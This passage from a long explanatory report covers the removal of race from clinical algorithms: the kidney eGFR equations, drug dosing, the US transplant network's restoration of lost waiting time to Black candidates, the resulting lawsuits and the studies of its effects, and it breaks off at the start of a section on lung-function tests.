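Elsewhere, regional coalitions tried to get hospitals to remove race from clinical tools together. New York City's health department set up the Coalition to End Racism in Clinical Algorithms in 2021. Member hospital systems pledged to drop race from at least one of three tools, for kidney function, lung function and vaginal birth after a cesarean. In Philadelphia, the insurer Independence Blue Cross brought together the region's health systems to remove race from a longer list of tools. Neither coalition could force a hospital to act. But patients move between hospitals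 in the same city, so a joint change prevents some of the confusion that arises when one hospital switches alone.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools. But McGovern's account from October 2026 describes adoption of the new kidney equation as still uneven.

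### Two equations in one record

Suppose a Black man of 50 has a creatinine of 1.50 mg/dL. Miller and colleagues calculate that his eGFR is 62 under the 2009 equation and 56 under the new one. The new value is low enough for a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease if it persists, although his kidneys have not changed. While laboratories use different equations, he can get both results in the same week, and a doctor who compares them will see an apparent loss of about a tenth of his kidney function.

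For patients who aren't Black, the new equation usually raises the estimate instead of lowering it, which can hide a real decline in kidney function. For an 80-year-old white woman with a creatinine of 1.00, the estimate goes from 53 to 57. If her creatinine has risen to about 1.06 by the time the laboratory switches, her report will still show 53, and her kidney function will seem stable.

Miller and colleagues therefore say that computers should not plot old and new values on the same trend line. Laboratories could print both values for a while to help doctors reset each patient's baseline, but Miller and colleagues discourage this because several results may confuse people and would keep race in the calculation for longer. Keeping the values separate prevents false trends, but it also interrupts the real ones, which doctors use to judge how fast a disease is progressing. A hospital could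 avoid the problem by applying the new equation to a patient's old creatinine results. Besides creatinine, the equation needs only age and sex, so this wouldn't prolong the use of race. However, it wouldn't change any diagnosis or referral decision made at the time.

Michelle Estrella, a kidney specialist in San Francisco, told the panel McGovern covered that even small shifts in results worry patients who follow their own numbers. At Cook County Health, where most patients are Black or Latino, nobody on the staff opposed the change, but doctors had some hard conversations with patients newly classified as having kidney disease. A cystatin C test could have checked some of these new diagnoses, but 20 to 30% of the system's patients pay for their own care, so its cost was a concern.

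### Drug doses

Many drugs leave the body through the kidneys, so patients with poor kidney function need smaller doses. For nearly fifty years pharmacists have mostly worked these out with the Cockcroft-Gault equation, and many drug labels give their dosing cut-offs in its terms. It estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine) × 0.85 [if female]

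Say the man of 50 with a creatinine of 1.50 weighs 100 kg. Cockcroft-Gault gives 90 × 100 / 108 = 83 mL/min. His lab report lists 56, but that figure assumes a standard body surface of 1.73 square meters. If his own body surface is 2.2 square meters, his kidneys filter about 56 × 2.2 / 1.73 = 71 mL/min, which is the more suitable figure for dosing. If a drug's label calls for a lower dose below 60 mL/min, a doctor who uses the 56 will cut his dose, while a pharmacist who uses either of the other numbers won't.

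The Cockcroft-Gault equation never had a race term, so the new laboratory equation has not changed doses where pharmacists use Cockcroft-Gault. Powe's worry that Black patients would get too little of some drugs applies where doctors dose from the laboratory's eGFR. Some hospitals use both methods. At MultiCare, pharmacy leaders at first resisted the 2021 equation because they were concerned about dosing.

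Kidney organizations now want to retire Cockcroft-Gault. In 2024 KDIGO, which writes international kidney guidelines, recommended using a validated eGFR equation to dose drugs. *KDIGO 2024 clinical practice guideline on evaluation and management*, a primer for pharmacists, calls this one of the guideline's most important changes. Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* (2025) reports that an American expert group then took the same position and showed how to adjust eGFR for body size. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and five pharmacy organizations called for the change nationwide. They point out that Cockcroft-Gault predates today's creatinine tests and that the FDA's current recommendations for drug studies already favor eGFR.

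Older drug labels remain an obstacle because a new recommendation for studies does not change the dosing tables of drugs approved decades ago. In July 2026 the National Kidney Foundation started a network to help hospitals with the transition. It lists prescribers, pharmacists, laboratories, hospital software teams and the publishers of the drug references that pharmacists consult among those who have to coordinate.

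There is a strong case for replacing Cockcroft-Gault with the 2021 creatinine equation, but the new equation's errors would then affect drug doses. That is a good reason to add cystatin C when a drug has a narrow margin between a useful dose and a harmful one.

### Why Europe chose differently

In 2012 KDIGO recommended using the 2009 equation everywhere unless another was more accurate. Its 2024 guideline encourages health systems to use a validated equation that best fits their region. *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation*, a study from a Northern European health system, attributes this change partly to the United States switching to the 2021 equation for the sake of health equity. Since few Europeans are Black, most would get less accurate estimates from the 2021 equation.

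*Potential impact of NICE guidelines on referrals from primary care to nephrology* estimates from British data that replacing the MDRD equation with the 2021 one would reduce the number of people diagnosed with moderate to severe kidney disease by about a sixth. Older women would be the most likely to lose the diagnosis. Some of them may be better off without it, since the calculation can't show whose kidneys are failing.

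*Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The 2021 equation mainly affected the minority of Ghanaian or African Surinamese descent, whose values fell and among whom kidney disease became modestly more common. Values for everyone else rose marginally, and very few people overall changed category.

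Some European health systems have moved to an equation from the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC). It divides a patient's creatinine by the typical level in healthy people of the same sex, but doesn't specify which healthy people to use. Its developers have proposed separate reference levels for different populations, including one for Black Europeans. A laboratory would be using a race term again if it applied that level according to a patient's recorded race, but applying a single level to everyone would leave most of the error with the minority, as the 2009 equation does without its race multiplier. KDIGO's advice to choose what fits the region doesn't resolve this problem, because an equation can fit a region well on average and still fit some residents badly.

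### What changed in care

Supporters of the new equation expected it to get more Black patients to a kidney specialist in time. Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, tested this at Stanford Health Care. They used the records of 547,194 adults who had a creatinine or cystatin C test between January 2019 and September 2023. They counted quarterly referrals and visits to kidney specialists per 10,000 patients, fitted a trend to the rates before the switch to the new equation, and checked whether later rates departed from it. They also adjusted for how busy the clinics were, because the median wait after a referral had grown from 32 days to 100.

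After Stanford switched equations, Black patients' reported eGFR fell by 10% on average, and 18% of their results moved to a more severe stage. For other patients, reported eGFR rose by 5%, and 12% of results moved to a milder stage. But there was no statistically significant change in specialist care. Black patients had an estimated 34 referrals and 188 visits per 10,000 each quarter, compared with 38 referrals and 189 visits if Stanford had kept the old equation.

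Cusick and colleagues suggest that doctors' referrals depend on protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure as well as eGFR. In addition, 58% of the changes in stage were between the two mildest stages, where a referral is unlikely anyway.

The projected effects had been much larger, though estimates differed widely. Robeznieks cites a study estimating that dropping the race adjustment would make 300,000 more Black Americans eligible for referral to a specialist. Charles and colleagues cite a later projection that the refitted 2021 equation would move 584,000 Black adults to a more advanced stage of kidney disease but make only 41,800 more eligible for referral.

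Stanford's result is evidence against the larger figure, 300,000, but hardly against the smaller one, 41,800. The United States has roughly 30 million Black adults, so 41,800 referrals would be about 14 per 10,000. Spread over the seven quarters studied after the switch, that is 2 extra referrals per 10,000 each quarter, on top of the usual 33. Stanford saw only about 12,000 Black patients a quarter and referred about 39 of them, far too few to detect such a small increase. If all 300,000 people had been referred over the same period, the rate would have risen by more than 40%. The study's margin of error runs from a 43% fall to a 23% rise, which rules out an increase that large, at least at Stanford. The comparison is rough, because hospital patients are sicker than the general public and some of those who newly qualified may already have had a specialist.

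Cusick and colleagues did not examine prescriptions or access to transplants. A referral depends on a doctor's judgment, which a few points of eGFR may not change, but those points can determine whether a patient meets the fixed cut-off for transplant waiting time.

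## How the US transplant network gave back lost waiting time

When a donor kidney becomes available in the United States, a computer ranks the compatible patients on the national waiting list, and their hospitals receive offers in that order. The system belongs to the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a nonprofit that has long run the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) under a federal contract. Waiting time counts most in the ranking. According to the federal court opinion in *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, published on FindLaw, each day of waiting adds 1/365 of a point to a patient's score, or one point a year.

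### When the clock starts

Registering for a transplant does not by itself start the clock. An adult candidate's waiting time begins on the earliest of these dates:

- the day of registration, if the candidate's eGFR is already 20 or lower
- the later day on which it falls to 20
- the day the candidate began regular dialysis, in which a machine does the kidneys' filtering

Waiting time counts from the date dialysis began, even if the patient registers years later, but a low eGFR from before registration does not count. A patient who had an eGFR of 19 in 2018 and registered in 2020, without having started dialysis, begins accruing waiting time in 2020.

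The race term delayed the start of waiting time in two ways. The 2009 equation multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159, so the unadjusted value had to fall to 17.3 before the reported one reached 20. For a patient whose kidneys lose 2 mL/min a year, the delay is about 16 months. With the older MDRD equation, which used a multiplier of 1.212, it is about 21 months. The term could also postpone registration, since a doctor who sees an eGFR of 23 may not yet think of a transplant. Organ Donation Alliance's *eGFR Patient Notification Letter* (2023), a sample for hospitals to send to candidates, mentions both effects.

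### A ban, then a repair

On July 27, 2022, the OPTN banned race-based eGFR for all its purposes. Until then, its policy had not specified whether hospitals should include race in the calculation. Hospitals now had to use a race-neutral formula for new decisions, but a Black candidate whose waiting time had started late kept the late start date.

A separate rule, in force from January 5, 2023, restored the lost waiting time. Its text is in OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022). Every kidney transplant program (the hospital department that registers candidates and performs the operations) had to notify its candidates, search their records and request an earlier start date for everyone who qualified. It had to attest by January 3, 2024, that it had finished. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased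 Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* incorrectly dates the rule's announcement to December 2023, only weeks before that deadline.

The August 2022 draft let programs choose whether to take part. In *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, Poff (2022) told the OPTN's board that the working group had expected opposition to a requirement, especially from large programs with long lists, but that the most frequent public comment was that all programs should have to take part. Under the optional version, a patient's credit would have depended on which hospital had registered them. The two committees in charge agreed that autumn to require participation, and the board approved the change on December 5.

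The committees were less strict about enforcement. The working group at first wanted each program to send the OPTN a full list of the Black candidates it had found eligible and ineligible. But the draft had not included this data collection, so adding it would have required another round of public comment. The committees preferred to start quickly and settled for a signed statement from each program. The statements didn't show whom a program had left out, so the OPTN could not check them without asking for the hospital's files.

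### Who qualified

A candidate qualified if the OPTN's computer system listed them as Black or African American and a document showed an eGFR that was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or lower without it. In the OPTN kidney committee's examples, a candidate whose result was 22 with the race term and 19 without it qualified, but one with results of 14 and 11 did not, because both were already below 20.

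This condition came out of a disagreement about patients on dialysis. Some committee members wanted to exclude them because doctors refer patients of every race too late, and compensating only some of them seemed unfair. They also doubted that hospitals could find blood tests from before these patients joined the list. Other members replied that the race term could have caused the late referral. The committees included dialysis patients but required a test result that the race term had kept above 20.

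The condition ties the credit to the harm, but it also makes the credit depend on luck. With the 2009 equation, only reported values between 20 and about 23.2 count. A patient whose kidneys fail gradually passes through that range, as the candidate with 14 and 11 probably did, but may not have had a blood test then. People who rarely saw a doctor are the least likely to have the right test on file, though they may have lost as much time as anyone.

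The committees considered giving every approved candidate the same amount of time but rejected the idea because individual losses varied so much. A flat credit for all Black candidates would have reached people without records, but it would have given some candidates far too much time and others far too little.

### Evidence and the search for it

A program could submit an old lab report that showed values both with and without the race adjustment, as reports from large companies such as Labcorp and Quest did. If a report had only the race-adjusted value, the program could recalculate it without race. The candidate's physician or surgeon had to sign the request.

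The committees discussed requiring the 2021 equation for recalculations but decided to accept any race-neutral formula. For some patients, this determines whether they get a credit. For a 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.4, an old report based on the 2009 equation would show about 22.3 as the "Black" value and 19.2 as the "non-Black" value. The 19.2 qualifies him for a credit, but the 20.5 from the 2021 equation does not. The kidney task force had rejected the "non-Black" value as too low for Black patients, but a low value helps a patient who needs waiting time. Accepting it also allowed hospitals to use millions of reports that already had both numbers on them.

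Transplant programs had to find the evidence, although patients could bring their own. Organ Donation Alliance's *Transplant Quality Corner* (2023) warned programs that had never used the race term that their candidates might still have race-adjusted results from before their referral. WHYY, Philadelphia's public radio station, reported that staff often worked evenings and weekends looking for tests that were years old. The OPTN gave programs a tool that listed their Black candidates. The OPTN's contractor expected to spend 490 hours setting up the scheme and 375 running it, so the hospitals did most of the work.

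Programs had to notify candidates of every race, once before the search and once after it. The kidney committee had wanted to send the second notice only to candidates recorded as Black, but the Minority Affairs Committee asked that everyone get it. Notifying everyone gave Black patients whose race the hospital had recorded wrongly a chance to object.

### A worked credit

Suppose a Black woman had a blood test on March 1, 2019, and the lab reported two eGFR values, 22 for Black patients and 19 for others. Nobody referred her for a transplant. She began dialysis on November 1, 2020, and registered on the transplant waiting list in June 2021.

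Under the ordinary rules, her waiting time starts on November 1, 2020. The waiting-time modification moves the start to March 1, 2019, which gives her 20 more months (611 days), or 611/365 = 1.67 more points.

She qualifies under the policy because she is registered as Black and her result was above 20 with the race term and below 20 without it. The policy text doesn't specify how to set the new date, but Poff gives the example of a dialysis patient whose waiting time is backdated to the qualifying test. Her registration date does not limit the credit.

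Her credit depends heavily on which test the hospital finds:

| Earliest test on file | eGFR with / without race term | New start | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2019 | 22 / 19 | March 1, 2019 | 20 months |
| January 1, 2020 | 21 / 18 | January 1, 2020 | 10 months |
| June 1, 2020 | 19 / 16 | No change | None |

A white woman with the same eGFR of 19 in March 2019 and the same dialysis and registration dates would start accruing waiting time in November 2020, because a low eGFR before registration does not count for her. The Black woman therefore ends up 20 months ahead of her. Poff describes the credit as the exact amount of time a candidate would have received under a race-neutral calculation, but that is true only if the Black woman would have registered on the day of her test, and few patients of any race register that quickly.

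Some committee members had objected to this unfairness, and they had a point. But nobody can know when a particular doctor would have referred her if the report had shown only 19, so any assumed delay would have been a guess. The OPTN gave the benefit of the doubt to patients whom the old rule had disadvantaged, which was also a value judgment, though a reasonable one for a repair.

Dexter Welch, the plaintiff in the court opinion, received a much larger credit. In late 2023 Vanderbilt University Medical Center found a test from September 11, 2011, that showed an eGFR of 23 with the race term and 19 without it. His waiting time had started with dialysis on April 24, 2018. The OPTN moved the start back by 2,417 days, which added 6.62 points to his score. But Vanderbilt had made him inactive on the list in October 2022 because of his poor health, and inactive candidates cannot receive a kidney.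 The points could help him only if he recovered enough to return to the active list.

Others got nothing because the rule covers only registered candidates. When the board approved the rule, Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient on the kidney committee, spoke of patients who had died waiting for the chance to register, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Patients who were never referred have no transplant program to search their records. Some of them will probably never find out what they lost because of the race term, as Jazmin Evans, a kidney patient, pointed out in The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025).

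### Why the OPTN had to tighten the rule

The work continued after January 2024 because a patient who registers today may have a race-adjusted result from 2018. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, programs must keep notifying new candidates, checking their records and requesting modifications.

By spring 2024 the OPTN's compliance committee had concluded that programs needed clearer instructions. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, reports that some programs might not be telling candidates whether they qualified or whether the OPTN had granted a request. This was partly because of how the 2023 rule was worded. Its section on notices required programs only to tell candidates what the programs themselves had to do. The requirement to tell candidates whether they were eligible was in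 the clause about the signed statement, which no longer applied after the deadline. The rule also didn't specify where a program had to look for old tests, so one hospital could call every outside laboratory while another checked only its own records.

OPTN's *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) sets out the amendment, which took effect on September 10, 2025. Each program now needs a written procedure for confirming a candidate's race, sending notices and searching for evidence, including a list of the sources it will check. It must document the results of the search in the candidate's medical record. It must also tell every candidate that modifications exist and whether they qualify. If it requests a modification, it must tell the candidate the OPTN's answer within ten business days. The amendment also makes explicit that programs must assess candidates who need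 more than one organ.

Programs still choose their own sources, because the Minority Affairs Committee thought a standard list would not suit hospitals with different records and resources, so a program can comply with a rather short list. But the OPTN can now read the list, and it planned to review every program's procedure within the first year.

The most disputed part concerned candidates who had registered since January 4, 2024, and might not have heard whether they qualified. The Minority Affairs Committee wanted programs to go back and tell them. A change that applied only to future candidates would not have helped this group. Four of the five OPTN committees that commented, all but the one that represents patients, raised concerns or objected, mostly because of the extra work. Some members also thought it unfair to impose new duties retroactively. The Minority Affairs Committee kept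 the requirement and gave programs until September 11, 2026, to comply.

### The lawsuits

By October 2024, patients had filed at least ten lawsuits against UNOS (Robinson 2024, *Patients Sue UNOS, Hospitals Over Race-Based Calculation for Transplant Eligibility*). In one proposed class action, UNOS argued that its policy had been "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores (Law360, *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*). This was true of the policy before July 2022. But the network had set the cut-off of 20 and accepted race-adjusted scores for it, so the question of whether it should have acted sooner is still open.

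Anthony Randall, who had spent more than five years on the waiting list, sued UNOS and Cedars-Sinai, his hospital in Los Angeles, in April 2023. In March 2024 the judge allowed his discrimination claims to proceed but not his request for a court order against the defendants, because he had since received a kidney and no longer needed the order, according to Midpage's *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024). Randall also wants to represent other Black patients, and in February 2026 the judge was still considering whether to certify the case as a class action, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

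Welch sued UNOS and Vanderbilt in 2024, partly under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in programs that receive federal financial assistance. In February 2025 the judge rejected the Title VI claim against UNOS, ruling that the government pays UNOS for a service and that this isn't "assistance". The surviving claims included one against UNOS under Tennessee's civil rights law and federal and state discrimination claims against Vanderbilt (Midpage, *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing*, 2025).

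A year later a federal judge in Georgia let a Title VI claim against UNOS go ahead, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. The plaintiff, Cleveland Holt, is a veteran who learned from a hospital that he should have been on the list in 2016 instead of 2019, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. The two rulings may not conflict, because the Tennessee judge also found the allegation of federal assistance sufficient for a complaint and rejected it only after considering the evidence.

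In September 2025 another federal judge refused to dismiss claims by two more patients, Deon Santos and Mark Thompson. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a judge normally asks only whether the allegations would amount to discrimination if true, though Word In Black's *Ending Race-Based Test Helps Black Kidney Patients* (2026) describes the decision as a ruling that the allegations constituted racial discrimination. None of these rulings settled whether UNOS or a hospital had broken the law.

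The repair both hurt and helped Welch's case. The judge rejected his request for a court order, partly because he already had his credit. But the judge held that he had sued in time, since he had not learned of the race term's effect on him until December 2023, when his surgeon told him about the credit. By searching its records and notifying him, the hospital had given him the information he needed to sue it. Hospitals that fear lawsuits therefore have a reason not to search their records, which is another argument for making the search compulsory.

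### The donor index

In October 2024 the OPTN also removed race from the kidney donor profile index, which ranks each donated kidney by how soon it is likely to fail after a transplant. The old version treated a kidney from a Black donor as about 20% more likely to fail than an otherwise identical one, which could make surgeons less willing to accept it. The change applied only to new offers, and the network provided no remedy for the old version's past effects.

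It is hard to see how anyone could have repaired the effects of a kidney's poor grade. A kidney that every hospital turned down in 2019 no longer exists, and no record shows which patient would have received it if its grade had been better. Waiting time was much easier to give back because it depends on a date in the OPTN's own database, and an old lab report could show what that date should have been.

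## What the restored waiting time changed, and for whom

By the deadline of January 3, 2024, all 230 active kidney transplant programs had signed a statement that they had searched their lists and requested every credit due. Howell (2024), in the OPTN's *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counted 14,701 modifications in that first year. The number of patients who received them was lower, at 13,528, because some people register at more than one hospital and hospitals sometimes corrected the same registration twice. The median credit was 1.7 years and the longest was 21. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* puts the average wait for a kidney at three to five years, so the median credit covered roughly a third to a half of it.

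Hospitals started slowly. In the first three months they obtained 598 credits, 4% of the year's total. Howell (2023) recorded in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* that only 12 of 232 programs had signed the statement by July 2023. About a hundred Black candidates a month were dying on the waiting list at the time, and any who died before receiving a credit could not benefit from it.

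UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* said the policies were "working as intended". It based this on these six-month figures, which showed that 6,103 credits had been processed and that 506 people with a credit had received a kidney. Some of the 506 would have received one anyway, but the figures did not show how many.

### The national study

*Wait Time Modifications for Black Transplant Candidates Affected by Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* (Khazanchi, Fleishman, Eneanya and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, March 2026) examines that question using national records from January 2022 to June 2025 on 181,314 adults actively waiting for a kidney, 56,344 of them Black. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that hospitals had obtained waiting-time credits for 21,119 candidates,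 with a median of 1.7 years per candidate and a total of 51,061 years. By the end of the study, 7,484 of these candidates had received a kidney.

To separate the effect of the credit from everything else, the researchers used an interrupted time series, which looks for a break in an earlier trend, as the Stanford study of referrals did. In its simplest form, the model for the monthly transplant rate is

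rate = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the policy

where "after" is 0 before the policy and 1 from then on. The coefficient b describes the old trend, c is the step up or down when the policy starts, and d allows the trend to change afterwards. The step measures the policy's effect only if the old trend would otherwise have continued.

Among Black candidates, the transplant rate immediately rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval, 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 a month, or about 3 over the remaining thirty months, which The Philadelphia Inquirer describes as leveling off. The rate fell just as fast among all other candidates, who had seen no significant initial increase, so the decline doesn't show that the waiting-time credit was losing its effect.

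That comparison group makes the result much more convincing, because if surgeons had just had more kidneys to transplant from January 2023, the rate should have jumped for everybody. The increase for Black candidates is also consistent with an effect of the restored waiting time, since it came in kidneys from deceased donors, for which waiting time matters. Transplants from living donors, who usually choose the recipient, did not change significantly.

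The method can't rule out the effect of other changes that affected mainly Black candidates at about the same time. The OPTN had banned race-based eGFR in July 2022, in the middle of the study's single year of "before" data, and many laboratories switched equations that same year. Both changes let Black patients qualify earlier without any credit. The model's 5.3 is also better read as a higher level over the following period than as a sudden jump, because hospitals obtained only 145 credits in January and February 2023, too few to lift a national rate.

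### What the monitoring reports add

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyzes transplant data under a federal contract, had already studied the fourteen months on either side of the policy. In *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, Lyden, Miller and colleagues followed 166,099 adults and adjusted for age, diagnosis, insurance, education, time on dialysis and other characteristics. The rate of deceased-donor transplants rose significantly for Black candidates but not for other candidates with similar characteristics and time on the list.

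The OPTN's own two-year report, *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024), is weaker evidence. It compares unadjusted averages from before and after the July 2022 ban, so it mixes the effects of the ban and the credit. In the report, a Black candidate's chance of receiving a deceased-donor kidney within a year of registering rose from 23.7% to 26.9%, which Li counts among the signs that the policy had worked. But the chance for Asian candidates, who could not get a credit, rose by just as much, from 18.0% to 21.3%. White and Hispanic candidates each gained about one percentage point.

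Li's figures on dialysis are more informative. The share of Black recipients who got their kidney before they needed dialysis rose from 11.5% (1,612 people) to 15% (2,474 people). More Black candidates also started their waiting time with a blood test instead of dialysis, as expected once the race term no longer raised their results above 20.

The two bodies agree that more Black candidates got kidneys and that there is no sign yet of an effect on deaths. Between the two periods in Li's report, deaths on the waiting list fell by 17% among Black candidates, compared with 19% among white candidates and 29% among Hispanic candidates. Lyden and colleagues also found that mortality declined, with no apparent difference between Black and other candidates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be, because both used the same national records and Howell worked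 on both sets of analyses.

Most people with a credit were still waiting when Lyden and colleagues did their study, so an effect on deaths could appear later. There could also already be an effect that is hard to detect, because a kidney given to one candidate can't go to another.

### A third of which candidates?

Rohan Khazanchi, who led the national study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer he was surprised that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received a credit. The study's totals give a higher share: 21,119 of 56,344 Black candidates, or 37%. A share below one third would require more than 63,000 Black candidates. The discrepancy may be because the 56,344 were all actively waiting, while hospitals can also request credits for inactive candidates, as Vanderbilt did for Dexter Welch.

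"Fewer than one in three" is closer to the results for the first year alone. Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found that 32% of Black candidates' listings received a credit in that year (reported in Glasgow, 2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*). Counting patients instead of listings gives about 35%, which is Howell's 13,528 divided by the 39,062 Black patients who were on the list at any point in the year to July 2023. "About a third" is therefore a fair summary, since a more exact figure depends on the choice of denominator.

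The denominator of each percentage is everyone registered as Black, including people who never lost any time, such as a patient whose kidneys failed after the laboratories had switched equations. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of the harm the OPTN repaired. Measuring that would require dividing by the number of candidates whom the race term had kept above 20, and nobody has counted them. When the OPTN invited comments on the plan in 2022, its Data Advisory Committee pointed out the need to know which patients did not get a correction, and why, but the programs' signed statements did not include this information.

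### Records that hospitals could not find

In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 274 Black candidates UNOS had listed for Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant center in Illinois.

| What happened | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received a credit | 109 | 39.8% |
| No qualifying lab result found | 104 | 38.0% |
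| Already removed from the list | 26 | 9.5% |
| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9.5% |
| Had died | 9 | 3.3% |

The UNOS list identified 274 candidates whom the hospital had to check. Obayemi and colleagues call them all eligible, although being listed did not establish that they qualified. Among the 213 who were still waiting, staff found proof that just over half qualified. The 109 successful candidates gained a total of 298 years of waiting time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7, which matched the national median. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney.

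Staff searched Northwestern's own electronic records by hand for old results. Many patients had their blood drawn elsewhere, at an emergency room, a family doctor's office or a commercial laboratory, and the hospital may not have been able to see those results. Of the candidates who got a credit, 62% had an eGFR on file from when they registered, compared with 41% of the others. For more than half of those without a credit, the hospital relied on blood tests taken during dialysis, which often come too late to show when the patient first qualified.

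A search may therefore find nothing because the right test is stored in another company's computer, and a few phone calls would locate it. Or the patient may have had no blood test until their kidneys failed, an emergency doctors call "crashing onto dialysis", in which case no search can help. Obayemi and colleagues recommend having staff guide patients through requesting old results and giving patients scripts for calling clinics.

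Some clinics and health systems have reportedly erased old race-adjusted results. A hospital might have good reason to remove them, since a doctor could still act on them by mistake. But patients can also use these results to prove that they lost waiting time because of the race term, so an institution that plans to repair past decisions should archive the old values before it cleans up its records.

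The chance of a credit varied between hospitals. Obayemi and colleagues cite two other centers where 26% and 54% of Black candidates received one, and Schold found variation across the country. Some hospitals may have searched harder, while others may have had more patients who qualified. Schold suspects that patients with better access to care had more old tests to find. At Northwestern, insurance, education and neighborhood deprivation did not differ significantly between candidates who got a credit and those who did not. This is mild evidence against Schold's suspicion, but the sample was small, and everyone in it had already gotten onto a transplant list.

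This problem also affects another of Schold's results, that candidates with a credit were more likely to get a deceased-donor kidney. People with old blood tests on file had been seeing doctors for years, and they had to survive until the hospital reached their name, so they might have done better than the other candidates even without a credit. The national time series avoids this problem because it compares all Black candidates before and after the policy, whether or not they got a credit.

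The largest group the repair missed was probably people who were never on the waiting list. Obayemi and colleagues cite earlier estimates that about 70,000 Black patients could benefit from a race-neutral calculation. That is more than the number of Black candidates in the national study, so many of the 70,000 were presumably people no doctor had referred.

The restored waiting time also came too late for most people whom the race term had delayed in earlier years. Of the registrations that received a credit in the first year, 55% dated from 2022 or 2023 and only 6% from before 2018, although the first equation with a race term appeared in 1999. Most of the earlier candidates had already received a kidney, left the list or died. The 26 Northwestern patients who already had a transplant could not get back any extra years they may have spent on dialysis.

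### Who moved down the list

The credit did not add any kidneys to the supply. Each donated kidney goes to one person, and when one candidate moves up the ranking, others move down. Yet transplants for everyone else rose in both of the years after July 2022, as the yearly totals from Howell's and Li's reports show (each year runs from late July):

| Year | Black recipients | All others | Black share |
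|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 7,032 | 17,829 | 28.3% |
| 2021–22 | 6,961 | 17,474 | 28.5% |
| 2022–23 | 7,910 | 18,925 | 29.5% |
| 2023–24 | 8,578 | 19,208 | 30.9% |

In 2023–24, patients who weren't Black received 1,734 more kidneys than two years earlier, but about 660 fewer than they would have received if the Black share of transplants had stayed at 28.5%. Their count rose while their share fell because the total number of transplants grew.

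The 660 figure is only a rough guide to how much the credit disadvantaged other patients. The ban on race-based eGFR also helped Black candidates, and their share of new registrations had risen slightly. The totals also include kidneys from living donors, which don't reduce the number available to others on the list.

The national study tested more directly for a loss, and HCPLive reports no significant change for candidates who weren't Black. It gives the estimate as 0.6 per 1,000 listings, with an interval from −1.8 to 0.7. The middle of that interval is below zero, so the estimate was probably a small fall that lost its minus sign. The data are compatible with no change, but also with every other value in the interval.

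The study doesn't rule out the possibility that most of the gain for Black candidates came at other candidates' expense. It had about 2.2 other candidates for each Black candidate, so if every extra kidney for a Black patient had come from someone else on the list, the others' rate would have fallen by 5.3 / 2.2, or about 2.4 per 1,000. A fall of 0.6 is a quarter of that, and a fall of 1.8, the bottom of the interval, is three-quarters. The loss is harder to detect than the gain that caused it because it is spread over more than twice as many people.

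In a commentary published with the study, the physician L. Ebony Boulware wrote that the findings suggest that better transplant care for Black patients "did not harm individuals of other races". This is fair if it means that no other group's transplant rate visibly fell. But some people must have waited longer, because the number of kidneys available on any given day is fixed.

A candidate who had been ahead only because the race term held someone else back had no strong claim to that place. Overtaken candidates have a stronger objection when a credit exceeds the time the other patient actually lost, as it may in the example of the two women with the same dialysis date. A member of the OPTN's Transplant Coordinators Committee warned in 2022 that credit for a result from two years before dialysis could disadvantage some patients.

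Some Black candidates also moved down the list. If a hospital never found a candidate's old tests, that candidate kept the late start date and fell behind other Black candidates whose hospitals had found theirs. The national analyses don't show this loss because they treat Black candidates as a single group, which gained on average.

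## Taking race out of the reference values for lung function

In April 2023, three months after the kidney waiting-time rule took effect, the American Thoracic Society (ATS), a professional body for lung specialists, advised laboratories to stop using race to interpret breathing tests. A breathing test measures lung function directly, and race affected only what counted as normal for the patient. In the kidney equation, race helped to estimate GFR, which doctors rarely measure. Researchers could check those estimates against measured GFR, but no gold standard exists to settle which lung equation is correct, as Vyas and Levy (2026) point out in *From Recommendation to Reality*.

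### How a breath becomes a result

In spirometry, a patient takes a full breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a device. VUMC's *Removing race improves accuracy of lung function testing in children* (2024) defines the two most important volumes, FEV1 as the air that comes out in the first second and FVC as all the air the patient can force out in one breath.

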